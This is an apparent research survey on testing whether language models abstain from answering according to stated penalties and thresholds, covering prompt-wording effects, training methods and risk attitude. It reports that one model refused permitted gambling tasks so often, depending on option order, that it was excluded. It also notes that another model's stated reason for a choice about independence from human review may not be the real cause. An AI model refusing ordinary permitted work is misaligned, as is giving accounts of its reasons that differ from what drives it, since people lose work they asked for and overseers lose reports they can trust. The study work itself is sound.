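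Several differences could explain this. SimpleQA asks for short facts, and a model may recognise that it doesn't know a fact more easily than it notices a wrong step in an expert problem. Most of RiskEval's models were also smaller or older than the four in the main experiment. The instructions differed too. RiskEval gave the models only the payoffs, but when the penalty was 0, the instructions in the SimpleQA comparison also told the model to make its best guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini could have followed that advice without considering the payoffs. The use of rewards instead of penalties is a less likely cause, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small trial with penalties. None of these studies covers the models released in late 2026.

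## Telling a response to stakes from a response to wording

Suppose a prompt offers the option to abstain and sets a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, and a model declines nine questions out of ten. The model may be declining because its answers are too uncertain to risk the penalty, or because the mention of abstaining makes it more likely to decline whatever the penalty is. A single abstention rate fits both explanations, so a tester has to vary the stakes and the wording separately.

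In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) did this with 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of four small open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Each model was tested after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and in its released version. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' reward version of the rule, telling the model in the prompt to abstain if its probability of being right was below a threshold, and that abstaining would receive a score equal to that threshold. A second version of the prompt added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rate on 500 trivia questions.

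| Prompt | No threshold | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made declining more valuable, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. A tester who had tried only the prompt with the line, at a threshold of 0.75, would have seen 91% abstention and might have called the models cautious.

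Including a threshold in the prompt raised abstention from 4% to 24% without the line and from 54% to 93% with it, but changing the threshold's value made no difference. Moon suggests that this fits Zong and colleagues' finding that a reward for declining strongly affects models, if models respond to whether there is a reward rather than to its size.

The model already abstained on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, so its rate had little room to rise. But Moon also tested four larger or different models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

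Other changes of wording had large effects too. At a threshold of 0.75 and without the "I abstain" line, abstention was 24% when Moon stated the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. When the prompt set no threshold but permitted "I don't know", abstention was 55%. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%, so the "I abstain" line probably worked by naming the reply, not by shortening it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) similarly reports that models answering true/false questions often chose an added "Unknown" option even when they could answer correctly, and that they also chose a random word put in its place.

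### Whether declining is available

If a model has a credence of 0.8 that the Danube passes through ten countries and it follows the stated threshold, it should answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 and decline at 0.9.

Suppose the model answers "ten" at a threshold of 0.9. Its credence may be higher than the tester thought, or it may just not decline questions. Adding the "I abstain" line can show which. If the model now declines at 0.9, the tester should try the same line at 0.5 and with no threshold. If the model declines there too, it is responding to the line, and its reply at 0.9 is not evidence about its credence.

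The released Tulu 3 behaved similarly. It declined 3% to 8% of questions without the line, depending on the threshold, and 76% to 82% with it.

### Whether decisions are monotone

If the Danube model answers at 0.5, declines at 0.75 and answers again at 0.9, no fixed credence can explain its choices, because declining at 0.75 requires a credence of 0.75 or less and answering at 0.9 requires one above 0.9. A model's decisions are monotone if, whenever it declines a claim at one threshold, it also declines it at every higher one.

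Moon checked this at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, without the "I abstain" line. On average, a checkpoint broke the rule on 13.5% of questions. The released OLMo 3 broke it on 40.1%, and one OLMo 2 checkpoint broke it on 1.4%.

These rates are hard to compare without knowing how often each model declines. A model that declined at random 70% of the time, independently at each of the five thresholds, would break the rule on about 71% of questions, and one that declined 5% of the time would break it on about 18%. At a threshold of 0.75, the released OLMo 3 declined 70% of questions and the released Tulu 3 declined 5%. OLMo 3 broke the rule five times as often as Tulu 3, which broke it on 8.2% of questions, but each broke it roughly half as often as a model declining at random at the same rate would.

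Some failures may be close decisions that a small change in the prompt could easily reverse. When Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions at a single threshold, OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45 questions. A stated threshold might also change the model's belief, in which case its choices could be sensible. Repeating each prompt would help with close decisions but not with changes in belief.

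Passing the check is weak evidence, because a model that declines every question always passes. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, the checkpoints failed on 2% of questions, averaged over three thresholds, largely because they declined nearly everything. Their choices are consistent with credences below 0.5 in almost every answer, which would be much too low. Moon converted each checkpoint's P(True) into a probability using questions with known answers, then had software give the model's answer whenever this probability was above 0.5. The software answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. The models answered 7% when the prompt included the "I abstain" line.

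The conversion has to suit the questions, though. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, whose questions cover less famous subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the software scored worse than it would have by declining every question.

### Whether the model uses a probability it is given

A model might fail to respond to a threshold because it has no usable estimate of its own reliability. Moon avoided this problem by putting an estimate in the prompt. For the Danube question, the prompt would show "ten" as a candidate answer, state that it has an 80% probability of being correct, explain the scoring rule, and ask whether to give that answer or abstain. The model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9.

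The score uses the probability the model assigns to giving the answer. Suppose this probability is 0.70 at the lower threshold and 0.62 at the higher one, a drop of 0.08. If the model followed the rule exactly, the drop would be 1. Now suppose the prompt states a probability of 95%, so the model should answer at both thresholds, but its probability of answering still falls from 0.90 to 0.86. That drop of 0.04 can't come from applying the rule, so the tester subtracts it from 0.08 and gets a responsiveness of 0.04.

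Moon calculated this from seven stated probabilities on 50 questions. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, and the best reached 0.093. A model that changed its choices around the right thresholds could still score as low as 0.22 if it changed them gradually, so it also helps to look at the stated probability at which a model switches from abstaining to answering. For the released OLMo 3, the point at which it was equally likely to do either rose from 0.55 to 0.68 as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. That shift was in the right direction but only about a third as large as it should have been.

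A model may also discount the probability it is given. Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's choices depended about as much on their own P(True) for the answer as on the supplied probability, so their low scores don't prove that they couldn't apply the rule. When Moon left out the question and answer and described only "a candidate answer", average responsiveness rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored 0.30 to 0.51. Wu, Tam and colleagues had likewise found that models made better choices about a bare gamble than about a question they had to answer.

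Two larger models with 14 billion parameters each, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better with a real question, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, though on only 20 questions each. But when they had to judge their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could compare a supplied probability with a threshold, but they didn't seem to do the same with their own confidence.

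A model could also follow the rule and still decline equally often at both thresholds if nearly all its credences were below 0.5 or above 0.9. That is hard to reconcile with the results for Qwen3-14B, which declined 63% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 but stated a confidence of 90% or more for 87% of its answers.

A model can also score well without responding to the stakes. OLMo 2 32B averaged 0.33 points per question at a threshold of 0.75, where declining everything would have earned zero. It was good at choosing which questions to answer, whatever the threshold. But without the "I abstain" line, it declined about as many questions at a threshold of 0.9 (37%) as at 0.75 (36%) or 0.5 (40%).

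### What counts as declining

Some replies plainly decline to answer, while others discuss the question at length without committing to an answer. Moon coded the replies using a language model to judge whether each one attempted an answer and a simple program to search its first sentence for phrases such as "not sure".

At a threshold of 0.75 and without the "I abstain" line, both methods counted 12.7% of replies as abstentions, and the language model counted another 7.7%, undeclared abstentions that the program missed. Nearly all abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were of this kind. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the language model agreed with Moon's checked labels 97.1% of the time, and the program agreed 83.8% of the time.

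The choice of grading method affected the count of correct answers withheld as well as the abstention rate. Moon compared the answers each model withheld with those it would have withheld if it had ranked its answers by P(True) and declined the same number. Across the four checkpoints where both grading methods allowed this comparison, the models withheld more correct answers than the P(True) ranking would have, by about 10 per 100 abstentions when the language model did the grading and about 30 when the program did. The two methods also judged correctness differently, so the gap between these results isn't due only to how they coded abstentions.

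Unfinished replies can make a model look cautious. A SmolLM3 checkpoint from midway through training scored 0.158 points per question at a threshold of 0.75, while all 12 main checkpoints scored below zero. The midway checkpoint had hit the length limit on 99% of its replies, and the grader had counted many of the fragments as abstentions.

The "I abstain" line nearly removes the coding problem, since the two methods disagreed on only 0.4% of replies when it was used. But the line also makes abstentions far more common, so a tester who uses it has to use it in every condition.

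### Multiple choice without a right option

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option maths questions. Choosing any remaining option lost points and abstaining earned zero, so abstaining was always best. For each model, they looked at questions it had answered correctly every time when the right option was present, so that they would not mistake ignorance of the maths for a failure to abstain.

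The table shows how often four of the models still chose a wrong option on those questions. In the first three columns, the instructions told the model to abstain if no option was valid. The last column uses the same scoring as the 1-point column but without that instruction.

| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 1, scoring rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% |
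| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 27.6% | 26.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% |

The instruction clearly mattered more than the size of the penalty, but it is less clear that the models ignored the stakes. A right answer earned 4 points, so with penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, answering breaks even when the chance of being right is about 0.11, 0.20 and 0.33. A model should abstain at all three penalties if it sees that no option is right, and answer at all three if it wrongly gives an option a 50% chance. The penalty would change the choice only for credences between 0.11 and 0.33, and the models may have had few of these.

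The advice also gave the models evidence that a question might have no right option, which is a reason to trust the best-looking option less. Part of the apparent effect of wording could therefore be a reasonable change of belief. Kim and Jung's method is still useful for testing whether a model can reject a bad set of options, but a test of stakes would need penalties that differ more and some questions that include the right option.

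### Training models to follow thresholds

Training might make models respond to stakes even if prompts don't. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first told 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer carried a penalty of between 1 and 100 points. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of questions. Similarly, the abstention rate in RiskEval hardly changed with the penalty.

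They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring replies more likely, and scored the replies by the usual penalty rule. On hard school maths problems, a Qwen3.5-4B model trained with no penalty was wrong 11.4% of the time, while one trained with a penalty of 10 was wrong 2.75% of the time and declined to answer 34% of the problems. Each model was trained for a single penalty, so the result doesn't show that any of them could respond to the stakes in a prompt. When one model saw different penalties in its prompts, the rate at which it declined changed by only 8 percentage points over the same range.

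In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a random threshold in each training prompt but found that the trained model's refusals didn't depend on it.

A likely cause is a standard step in the training method, which He, He and colleagues (2026) identify in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. Suppose a model gives eight replies to a question, four of them wrong and four abstaining. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong reply, the average score is −0.5, so wrong replies are 0.5 below average and abstentions 0.5 above. With a penalty of 9, the gaps are 4.5. The method then divides each gap by the standard deviation of the scores, which is also 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. In both cases a wrong reply gets −1 and an abstention gets +1, so the size of the penalty has no effect.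 It can have an effect only when a group of replies includes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues left out the division and scaled down the scores at high thresholds, gradually at first, so that large penalties wouldn't dominate training. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate went from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight question sets, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. On competition maths problems, it also responded to thresholds not used in training, up to 0.95.

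So one model can learn to follow stated thresholds. Whether it is then well calibrated depends on the subject. On two sets of school maths problems, the accuracy of its answers met every threshold tested. On the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, accuracy fell short of the thresholds by an average of 38 percentage points. He and colleagues used a single wording in training and testing. They report abstention rates, but not whether decisions on each question were monotone.

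Declining after such training doesn't show ignorance either. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model with penalties on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering across 500 easier questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When made to answer them, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run that removed the scoring signal from only the hard questions, so the model had learned from those questions to decline in general.

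Moon's training experiments tested the effect of wording directly. Moon trained the released OLMo 3 to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 only when a probability based on its P(True) was above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 0.5. At 0.75, also unseen, it answered 1%.

A second version, trained at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, looked much better. It answered 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75, and its decisions broke the monotonicity rule on only 0.1% of questions. It still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, mainly because its choices at new thresholds didn't match the training rule closely enough. The test is strict, because a model can fail it even if it answers fewer questions as the threshold rises, as this one did.

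A line unrelated to the stakes caused a more serious problem. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, both versions answered about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. The same line raised the untrained model's answer rate from 38% to 97%. The second version would have looked reliable on the monotonicity check alone, even though the added line made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

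Moon also asked whether the first version had learned about its own knowledge or only about which questions are hard. As a control, Moon trained OLMo 3 on labels from Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the number of questions it was supposed to answer the same. This control chose questions about as well as the version trained on OLMo 3's own labels. Moon concludes that the model had learned which questions are generally hard. In a smaller run with Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own labels worked better than another model's, so training can probably teach some models about their own knowledge.

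A trained response to thresholds is therefore evidence of knowledge only if the model can identify which of its answers are right better than the general difficulty of the questions would allow, and can still do so when the wording changes. The model from He and colleagues is the most promising candidate, but nobody has yet run both tests on it.

### A minimum set of controls

The conditions below would have exposed most of the problems in these studies. They all use the same claims and code abstentions the same way.

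| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No scoring rule and no mention of abstaining | how often the model declines unprompted |
| "I abstain" named as a reply, no threshold | how much abstention comes from naming the reply |
| "I abstain" named, thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 | whether abstention rises and decisions are monotone |
| The same three thresholds in a paraphrase, and again with a request for brevity | whether the response survives a change of wording |
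| Abstaining forbidden | whether the withheld answers were right |
| Probability supplied, with and without a real question | whether the model can apply a threshold |

For 500 claims, everything except the supplied-probability test takes 6,000 replies. That test can use a smaller sample, as Moon's did. The tester should also check some of the abstention coding by hand and count unfinished replies separately.

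If the budget allows only one comparison, it should be between two thresholds far apart, such as 0.5 and 0.9, in otherwise identical prompts. With the chosen wording, the model should answer a fair share of questions at the lower threshold, because if it already declines nearly all of them, it can't decline many more at the higher one.

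## Separating what a model believes from how cautious it is

A model's switching point can be far from its credence even if the model responds to the stakes, decides monotonically and ignores changes of wording. This is because the switching point also depends on the model's risk attitude, which is how much it prefers or avoids uncertain outcomes, apart from how likely it thinks they are. A model that declines may doubt the claim, or it may be fairly sure of the claim but unwilling to risk the penalty.

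Suppose a model has a credence of 0.93 in its answer and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. At a penalty of 9, the expected value of answering is 0.93 − 0.07 × 9 × 2 = −0.33, so the model declines. If it weighed gains and losses equally, the expected value would be +0.30 and it would answer. An observer who assumes equal weighting expects the model to answer whenever its credence is above 0.9, and so wrongly concludes that its credence is below 0.9.

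If losses count k times as much as gains, answering pays when p is greater than (1 − p)kλ, so the effective threshold is

p > kλ / (1 + kλ)

For k = 2 and λ = 9, this is 18/19, or about 0.947.

| Penalty λ | Threshold if neutral | Threshold if losses count double | Choice at a credence of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | answer |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.947 | decline |
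| 99 | 0.99 | 0.995 | decline |

Adding more penalties wouldn't separate the model's belief from its caution. The model answers when its odds, p/(1 − p), are greater than kλ, so its choices depend only on the odds divided by k. Here the odds are 13.3 and k is 2, which gives 6.6. A neutral model with odds of 6.6, which is a credence of 0.87, would make the same choice at every penalty.

If k is the same for every claim, the switching points still rank the claims correctly, so their AUROC doesn't change. But calibration becomes less accurate, and comparisons between models become less reliable because a cautious model can look less well informed than a bold one. A tester could pick the k that makes the switching points fit the share of claims that are true, but that assumes the model is calibrated, which is often what the tester wants to find out.

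### Matching the claim against a known chance

Economists have a method that removes the possible loss from the choice. The tester offers the model one prize, say 10 points, and two ways to win it. The model can bet that the claim is true, or it can enter a lottery with a known chance q of winning. If the model's credence in the claim is p and the prize has utility u, the bet is worth pu and the lottery is worth qu. Since u is the same in both, the model should choose the bet when q is below p and the lottery when q is above p. A model with a credence of 0.93 takes the bet at q = 0.92 and the lottery at q = 0.94, however loss-averse it is.

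*Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) presents this as a list of a hundred choices, with q rising from 1% to 100%. (BDM stands for Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who devised the original version.) The experimenter draws one row at random and pays whatever the person chose in it. Brown and Healy found that people answered truthfully when each row had its own screen, in random order, but not when they saw the rows as one list. Showing the rows separately is rarely practical with people, but it is easy with a model because each row can go in a new conversation. Halving the range after each choice finds the row where the model switches in seven choices, plus any repeats.

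The method assumes less than the penalty test does. Healy requires only that people never choose a gamble that is worse than another whatever happens. To read the switch as a probability, the tester must also assume that the model treats two bets alike whenever it thinks they have the same chance of the same prize. This property, called probabilistic sophistication, comes from Machina and Schmeidler's *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (1992) and is compatible with many attitudes to risk. Someone must also be able to check whether the claim is true before the prize is due.

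Language models may well violate the assumption about equal chances. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a bet on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls, or on an urn with 50 balls in an unknown mixture. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more consistently than people do. Betting on a claim is more like betting on the unknown urn, so a model with this preference would switch to the lottery too early, perhaps at q = 0.85 with a credence of 0.93. The experiment doesn't show how early, because the two urns are equally good bets for anyone with no reason to favour a colour, and even a faint preference for known odds would lead a model to choose the known urn every time. Lowering the known urn's chance of winning to 45% or 40% would measure how strong the preference is.

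A tester can also match the claim's denial against a bet with known odds. If the model switches at 0.85 for the claim and 0.03 for its denial, the two figures sum to 0.88, and the 0.12 shortfall from 1 measures how strongly the model avoids unknown odds. Its credence in the claim then lies between 0.85 and 0.97.

People sometimes err in the other direction, because they like to bet on themselves. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, asked people for their chance of finishing in the top half on a task. When the alternative to betting on their own result was a lottery with known odds, people reported chances 18% higher than they really believed. This estimate comes from a comparison with a new method, in which the alternative was a bet on the same person's performance in another task, so people were betting on themselves whichever option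 they chose. The average report under that method was a fairly modest 54%. A tester could adapt the method by replacing the lottery with a bet on the model's answer to a question drawn from a set that it is known to get right, say, 80% of the time.

When a model bets on the claim "my answer is correct", it also chooses the claim by choosing the answer. Pęski and Stewart (2025) point out in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* that a reward for accurate confidence can then make a bad answer score higher than a good one. Suppose a model gives its best option on a multiple-choice question a 0.4 chance of being right and knows that another option is wrong. It earns 1 point for a right answer, plus 2 points minus twice the squared error of its stated confidence. If it reports its confidence truthfully, the best option, rated at 40%, earns an average of 0.40 + 1.52 = 1.92 points, while the option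 it knows to be wrong, rated at 0%, earns 2.

Matching gives the model no reason to spoil its answer. If the tester draws q at random and pays out whichever bet the model prefers at that q, a model with credence p wins the prize with probability (1 + p²)/2. That is 0.58 for its best answer (p = 0.4) and 0.50 for the wrong one (p = 0). A simpler precaution is to collect the answer in an earlier conversation and not let the model change it.

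### Measuring caution first

A tester who wants to keep the penalties can measure the model's caution separately by offering it a lottery that wins 1 point with a known chance and loses 9 points otherwise, then raising the chance until the model accepts. The model in the example would start accepting at about 0.95, or at about 0.86 if the loss were 3 points. The tester uses these figures instead of 0.9 and 0.75 as the thresholds for claims at the same payoffs. If the model answers at a penalty of 3 and declines at 9, its credence is between 0.86 and 0.95. This range contains the true value of 0.93, which the uncorrected range of 0.75 to 0.9 misses.

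This correction doesn't depend on the reason for the caution. Someone who prefers a small sure sum to a chance at a large one may dislike risk, or may just have little use for the extra money. Economists work hard to tell these reasons apart, but the tester only needs to know the threshold, which either one raises.

The best-known test of this kind, by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, is also a list in Healy's format. One lottery pays $2 or $1.60 and the other pays $3.85 or $0.10, and the chance of getting the higher amount in each rises from 10% to 100% over ten rows. The riskier lottery has the higher average payoff from the fifth row on, so a person who waits until the seventh row to choose it is cautious.

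The weak point is the assumption that a model is as cautious about claims as about lotteries. A model can solve a lottery with stated odds by arithmetic, without ever applying the same rule to its own uncertainty. For example, the models in Wu, Tam and colleagues' study handled gambles on their own better than questions.

### Changing the prize and keeping the claim

All these methods treat belief as separate from the prize. Anscombe and Aumann's *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963) made that separation precise by combining two kinds of bet, which HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* describes as horse races and roulette. Bettors at a horse race rely on their own opinions, while a roulette wheel has known odds. In the combined bet, the prize for picking the winning horse is a voucher for a spin of the wheel instead of cash. Ramsey had worked out beliefs and values together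 from preferences alone, whereas Anscombe and Aumann could measure both against the wheel's known probabilities.

Changing the prize shouldn't change the belief. A tester can run the matching test on the same claim with prizes of 10 points, 1,000 points and an imaginary $10, and a model with a credence of 0.93 should switch at 0.93 each time. If it switches at 0.93 for the small prize and at 0.80 for the large one, no single credence explains its choices.

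A steady result is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the figure is right. Suppose the claim is that a patient has a serious disease, the model's credence is 0.8, and a prize is worth half as much to the model if the patient is ill. The bet on the claim is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the prize's full value. The lottery, which pays with probability q, is worth q × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.6q, so the model switches at q = 0.67 instead of 0.8. Every prize whose value halves in this way gives the same wrong number. Benoît and colleagues note that preferences of this kind can make it impossible to elicit beliefs truthfully. The problem is less likely with trivia than with medicine, because the answer to a trivia question is less likely to affect how much the model values the prize.

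The voucher idea also works with penalties. Suppose a draw for one prize has 100 tickets and the model starts with 50. A right answer adds one ticket and a wrong answer takes away nine. Only the chance of winning matters to an agent that maximises expected utility, so its threshold for answering is 0.9 however it values larger and smaller sums. A model that dislikes losing tickets, apart from the effect on its chance of winning, will still be too cautious.

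### If the model does not care about the points

A model can't spend points, and they vanish when the conversation ends. If neither option is worth anything to the model, its choice between betting on a claim and entering a lottery may reflect a habit or the order of the options. Researchers can detect the worst cases with easy questions. A model that prefers a 1% chance of the prize to a bet that Paris is the capital of France isn't trying to win. The model doesn't need to care about the points, as long as it plays to win when asked to, because its choices will then depend on its credence.

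The case is harder when a model also values something besides the payoffs. Suppose developers trained it to be helpful, so any answer is worth an extra 3 points to it. At payoffs of 1 and −9, it answers whenever p is above (9 − 3)/10, or 0.6. At payoffs of 10 and −90, the threshold is (90 − 3)/100, or 0.87, and it approaches 0.9 at larger multiples. A model without this bonus that counts losses double has a threshold of 0.947 at every multiple. Multiplying the payoffs can therefore help distinguish a fixed wish to answer from a steady dislike of losses.

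The tester may also be wrong about what counts as a prize for the model. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, had Claude Opus 5 choose between two sets of rules for itself. One let it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review. The other gave it an even chance of 80 or 10, which is 45 on average. It chose the guaranteed 14, and its stated reason was that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. A tester who counted independence as the prize would have to call this choice extremely cautious. The stated reason may not be the real cause of the choice, but it is a plausible alternative to extreme caution.

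### How cautious current models are

Older models often looked cautious. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini answer as if they were survey respondents from four cities. Both models chose more cautiously than the real respondents had.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested nine models, most of them from 2026. In the basic task, a model chose between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, and the researchers varied the sure amount to find where the model switched. In one experiment the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and a risk-neutral model would switch at about 9.5 tokens because the offers rose in whole tokens. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The researchers suggest that newer models increasingly just calculate the gamble's average payout and pick the larger amount.

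The results were different with dollars. The gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. At each average value, the models chose between the gamble and a sure amount, for 41 different sure amounts, and they faced each choice 50 times. The table shows how far below the gamble's average value the sure amount was when the models switched to it. The last two columns give rough equivalents for the penalty test, assuming the caution came entirely from giving losses extra weight.

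| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million | Threshold at λ = 9, small stakes | Threshold at λ = 9, large stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B | under 4% | under 4% | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |

At the top of the range, Sonnet 5 would have accepted a sure $7.6 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. GPT-5.6 had been almost perfectly risk-neutral with tokens, so a test that used only tokens at one scale would have missed its caution.

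The switching amount also depended on who would get the tokens for some models. Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 tokens when playing for itself and at 7.76 when playing for a person, and Opus 5 went from 9.10 to 7.98. GPT-5.6 switched at the same amount in both cases. A tester who measures caution with lotteries should therefore name the same beneficiary in the lotteries as in the test of claims. The format matters for some models too. Opus 5's switching amount changed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time, while those of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 didn't change.

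Refusals need to be treated separately from declined gambles. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. On the choice about independent decisions, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. A tester who counted those refusals as declined gambles would have mistaken an effect of option order for caution.

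All these gambles had even odds, but penalty tests depend on how models treat chances like 0.9 and 0.99. People are known to misjudge how much weight to give probabilities near 0 and 1. The thresholds in the table therefore need to be checked on lotteries with chances like 0.9 and 0.99 before anyone uses them in a real test.

### Fitting beliefs and costs to choices

In ordinary tasks nobody states the payoffs, so a researcher has to infer which payoffs the model is acting on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* with four clinical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. Models diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. In a separate conversation, they gave a probability that the patient had it. The researchers then looked for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case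 and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

Inferring how cautious a model is from its choices requires a separate estimate of its credence that the condition is present. A model choosing between diagnosing the condition and deferring should defer when the probability of a false alarm, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm, exceeds the loss from deferring. If a model defers at a credence of 0.85, its loss from deferring must be less than 15% of its loss from a false alarm, or less than 5% if its credence is actually 0.95.

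The next table shows how often the models' decisions matched the best choice under three sets of costs. "Reported" costs are those each model gave when asked about the task in general.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
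| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The fitted costs did better than the models' own accounts, partly because some tasks were easy to fit. In those tasks models deferred almost every time, and assigning a near-zero cost to deferring will match that behavior without explaining much. Yamin and colleagues also found that random errors in the probabilities hardly changed the costs, but overconfidence is an error in one direction, so this result doesn't show that the costs are robust to it.

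The last column points to a problem with using known odds to measure caution. Stating a probability in the prompt seems to change how cautious a model is, and every lottery includes a stated probability. The models deferred less when the prompt gave a probability, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. When the researchers supplied the true probabilities and assumed that the penalties would stay the same, their predictions of how much the decisions would improve had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement. When they let the penalties change too, the correlation was 0.75.

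Estimating everything at once from the choices is harder still. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, adds a third unknown to beliefs and utilities, which is how reliably an agent picks the option it values more. In simulations where the true values were known, choices under uncertainty revealed this reliability fairly well but could barely separate beliefs from utilities. Lotteries with known odds determine the utilities in theory, but replacing 25 of 50 uncertain choices with such lotteries narrowed the range of plausible utilities by only 0.8%. The lotteries weren't designed for this purpose, and Helzner expects better ones to narrow it more.

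The same paper applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose among insurance claims and among bets on urns, about 300 times at each of five randomness settings. With 30 items, the choices could determine at most 29 differences in value, but the description of the models' beliefs had 64 or 96 free parameters, so more data from the same design could not have recovered the beliefs. Matching one claim at a time against a known chance is slower, but each match has only one unknown number, which the choices can determine. Another approach is to check whether any utilities could reconcile a model's choices with its reported beliefs.

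### Whether growing caution is a mistake

Mikaelson and colleagues leave open whether models should become more cautious as the stakes rise. For a person with ordinary savings, greater caution makes sense. Someone with $100,000 and logarithmic utility would value the $10 gamble at almost exactly $10, but would trade the $10 million gamble for about $8.7 million, a discount of 13%. The discounts of the four frontier models grew by a similar amount over the same range, between 8 and 14 percentage points. Discounts of 5% or 10% on a $10 gamble are harder to defend, because nobody's standard of living depends on $5.

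In a test scored by points, the thousandth point is worth as much as the first, so a model told to maximise its total has no reason to accept a lower average in exchange for less risk. A model that does so is failing to follow its instructions. Its caution may still come from a habit that serves users well elsewhere. For example, Opus 5 chose the safer of two funds for a teachers' pension scheme, reasoning that the scheme owed its members fixed payments.

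Caution, whether reasonable or not, makes declining weaker evidence that a model doesn't know something. Suppose a model weights losses 2.85 times as heavily as gains, as Sonnet 5's choice at $10 million implies. At a penalty of 99, its threshold is 0.9965, so it would decline a claim it holds with a credence of 0.995. If we assumed that it weighted gains and losses equally, we would infer a credence below 0.99 and overestimate its doubt as at least 0.01 instead of 0.005.

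Answering is better evidence of a model's credence than declining. If a cautious model answers at a penalty of 9, its credence is at least 0.9, and that minimum is higher if the model gives extra weight to losses. This holds as long as the model takes the penalty into account and has no separate tendency to answer. When the model declines, the tester can't infer a similar upper limit without measuring how cautious it is.

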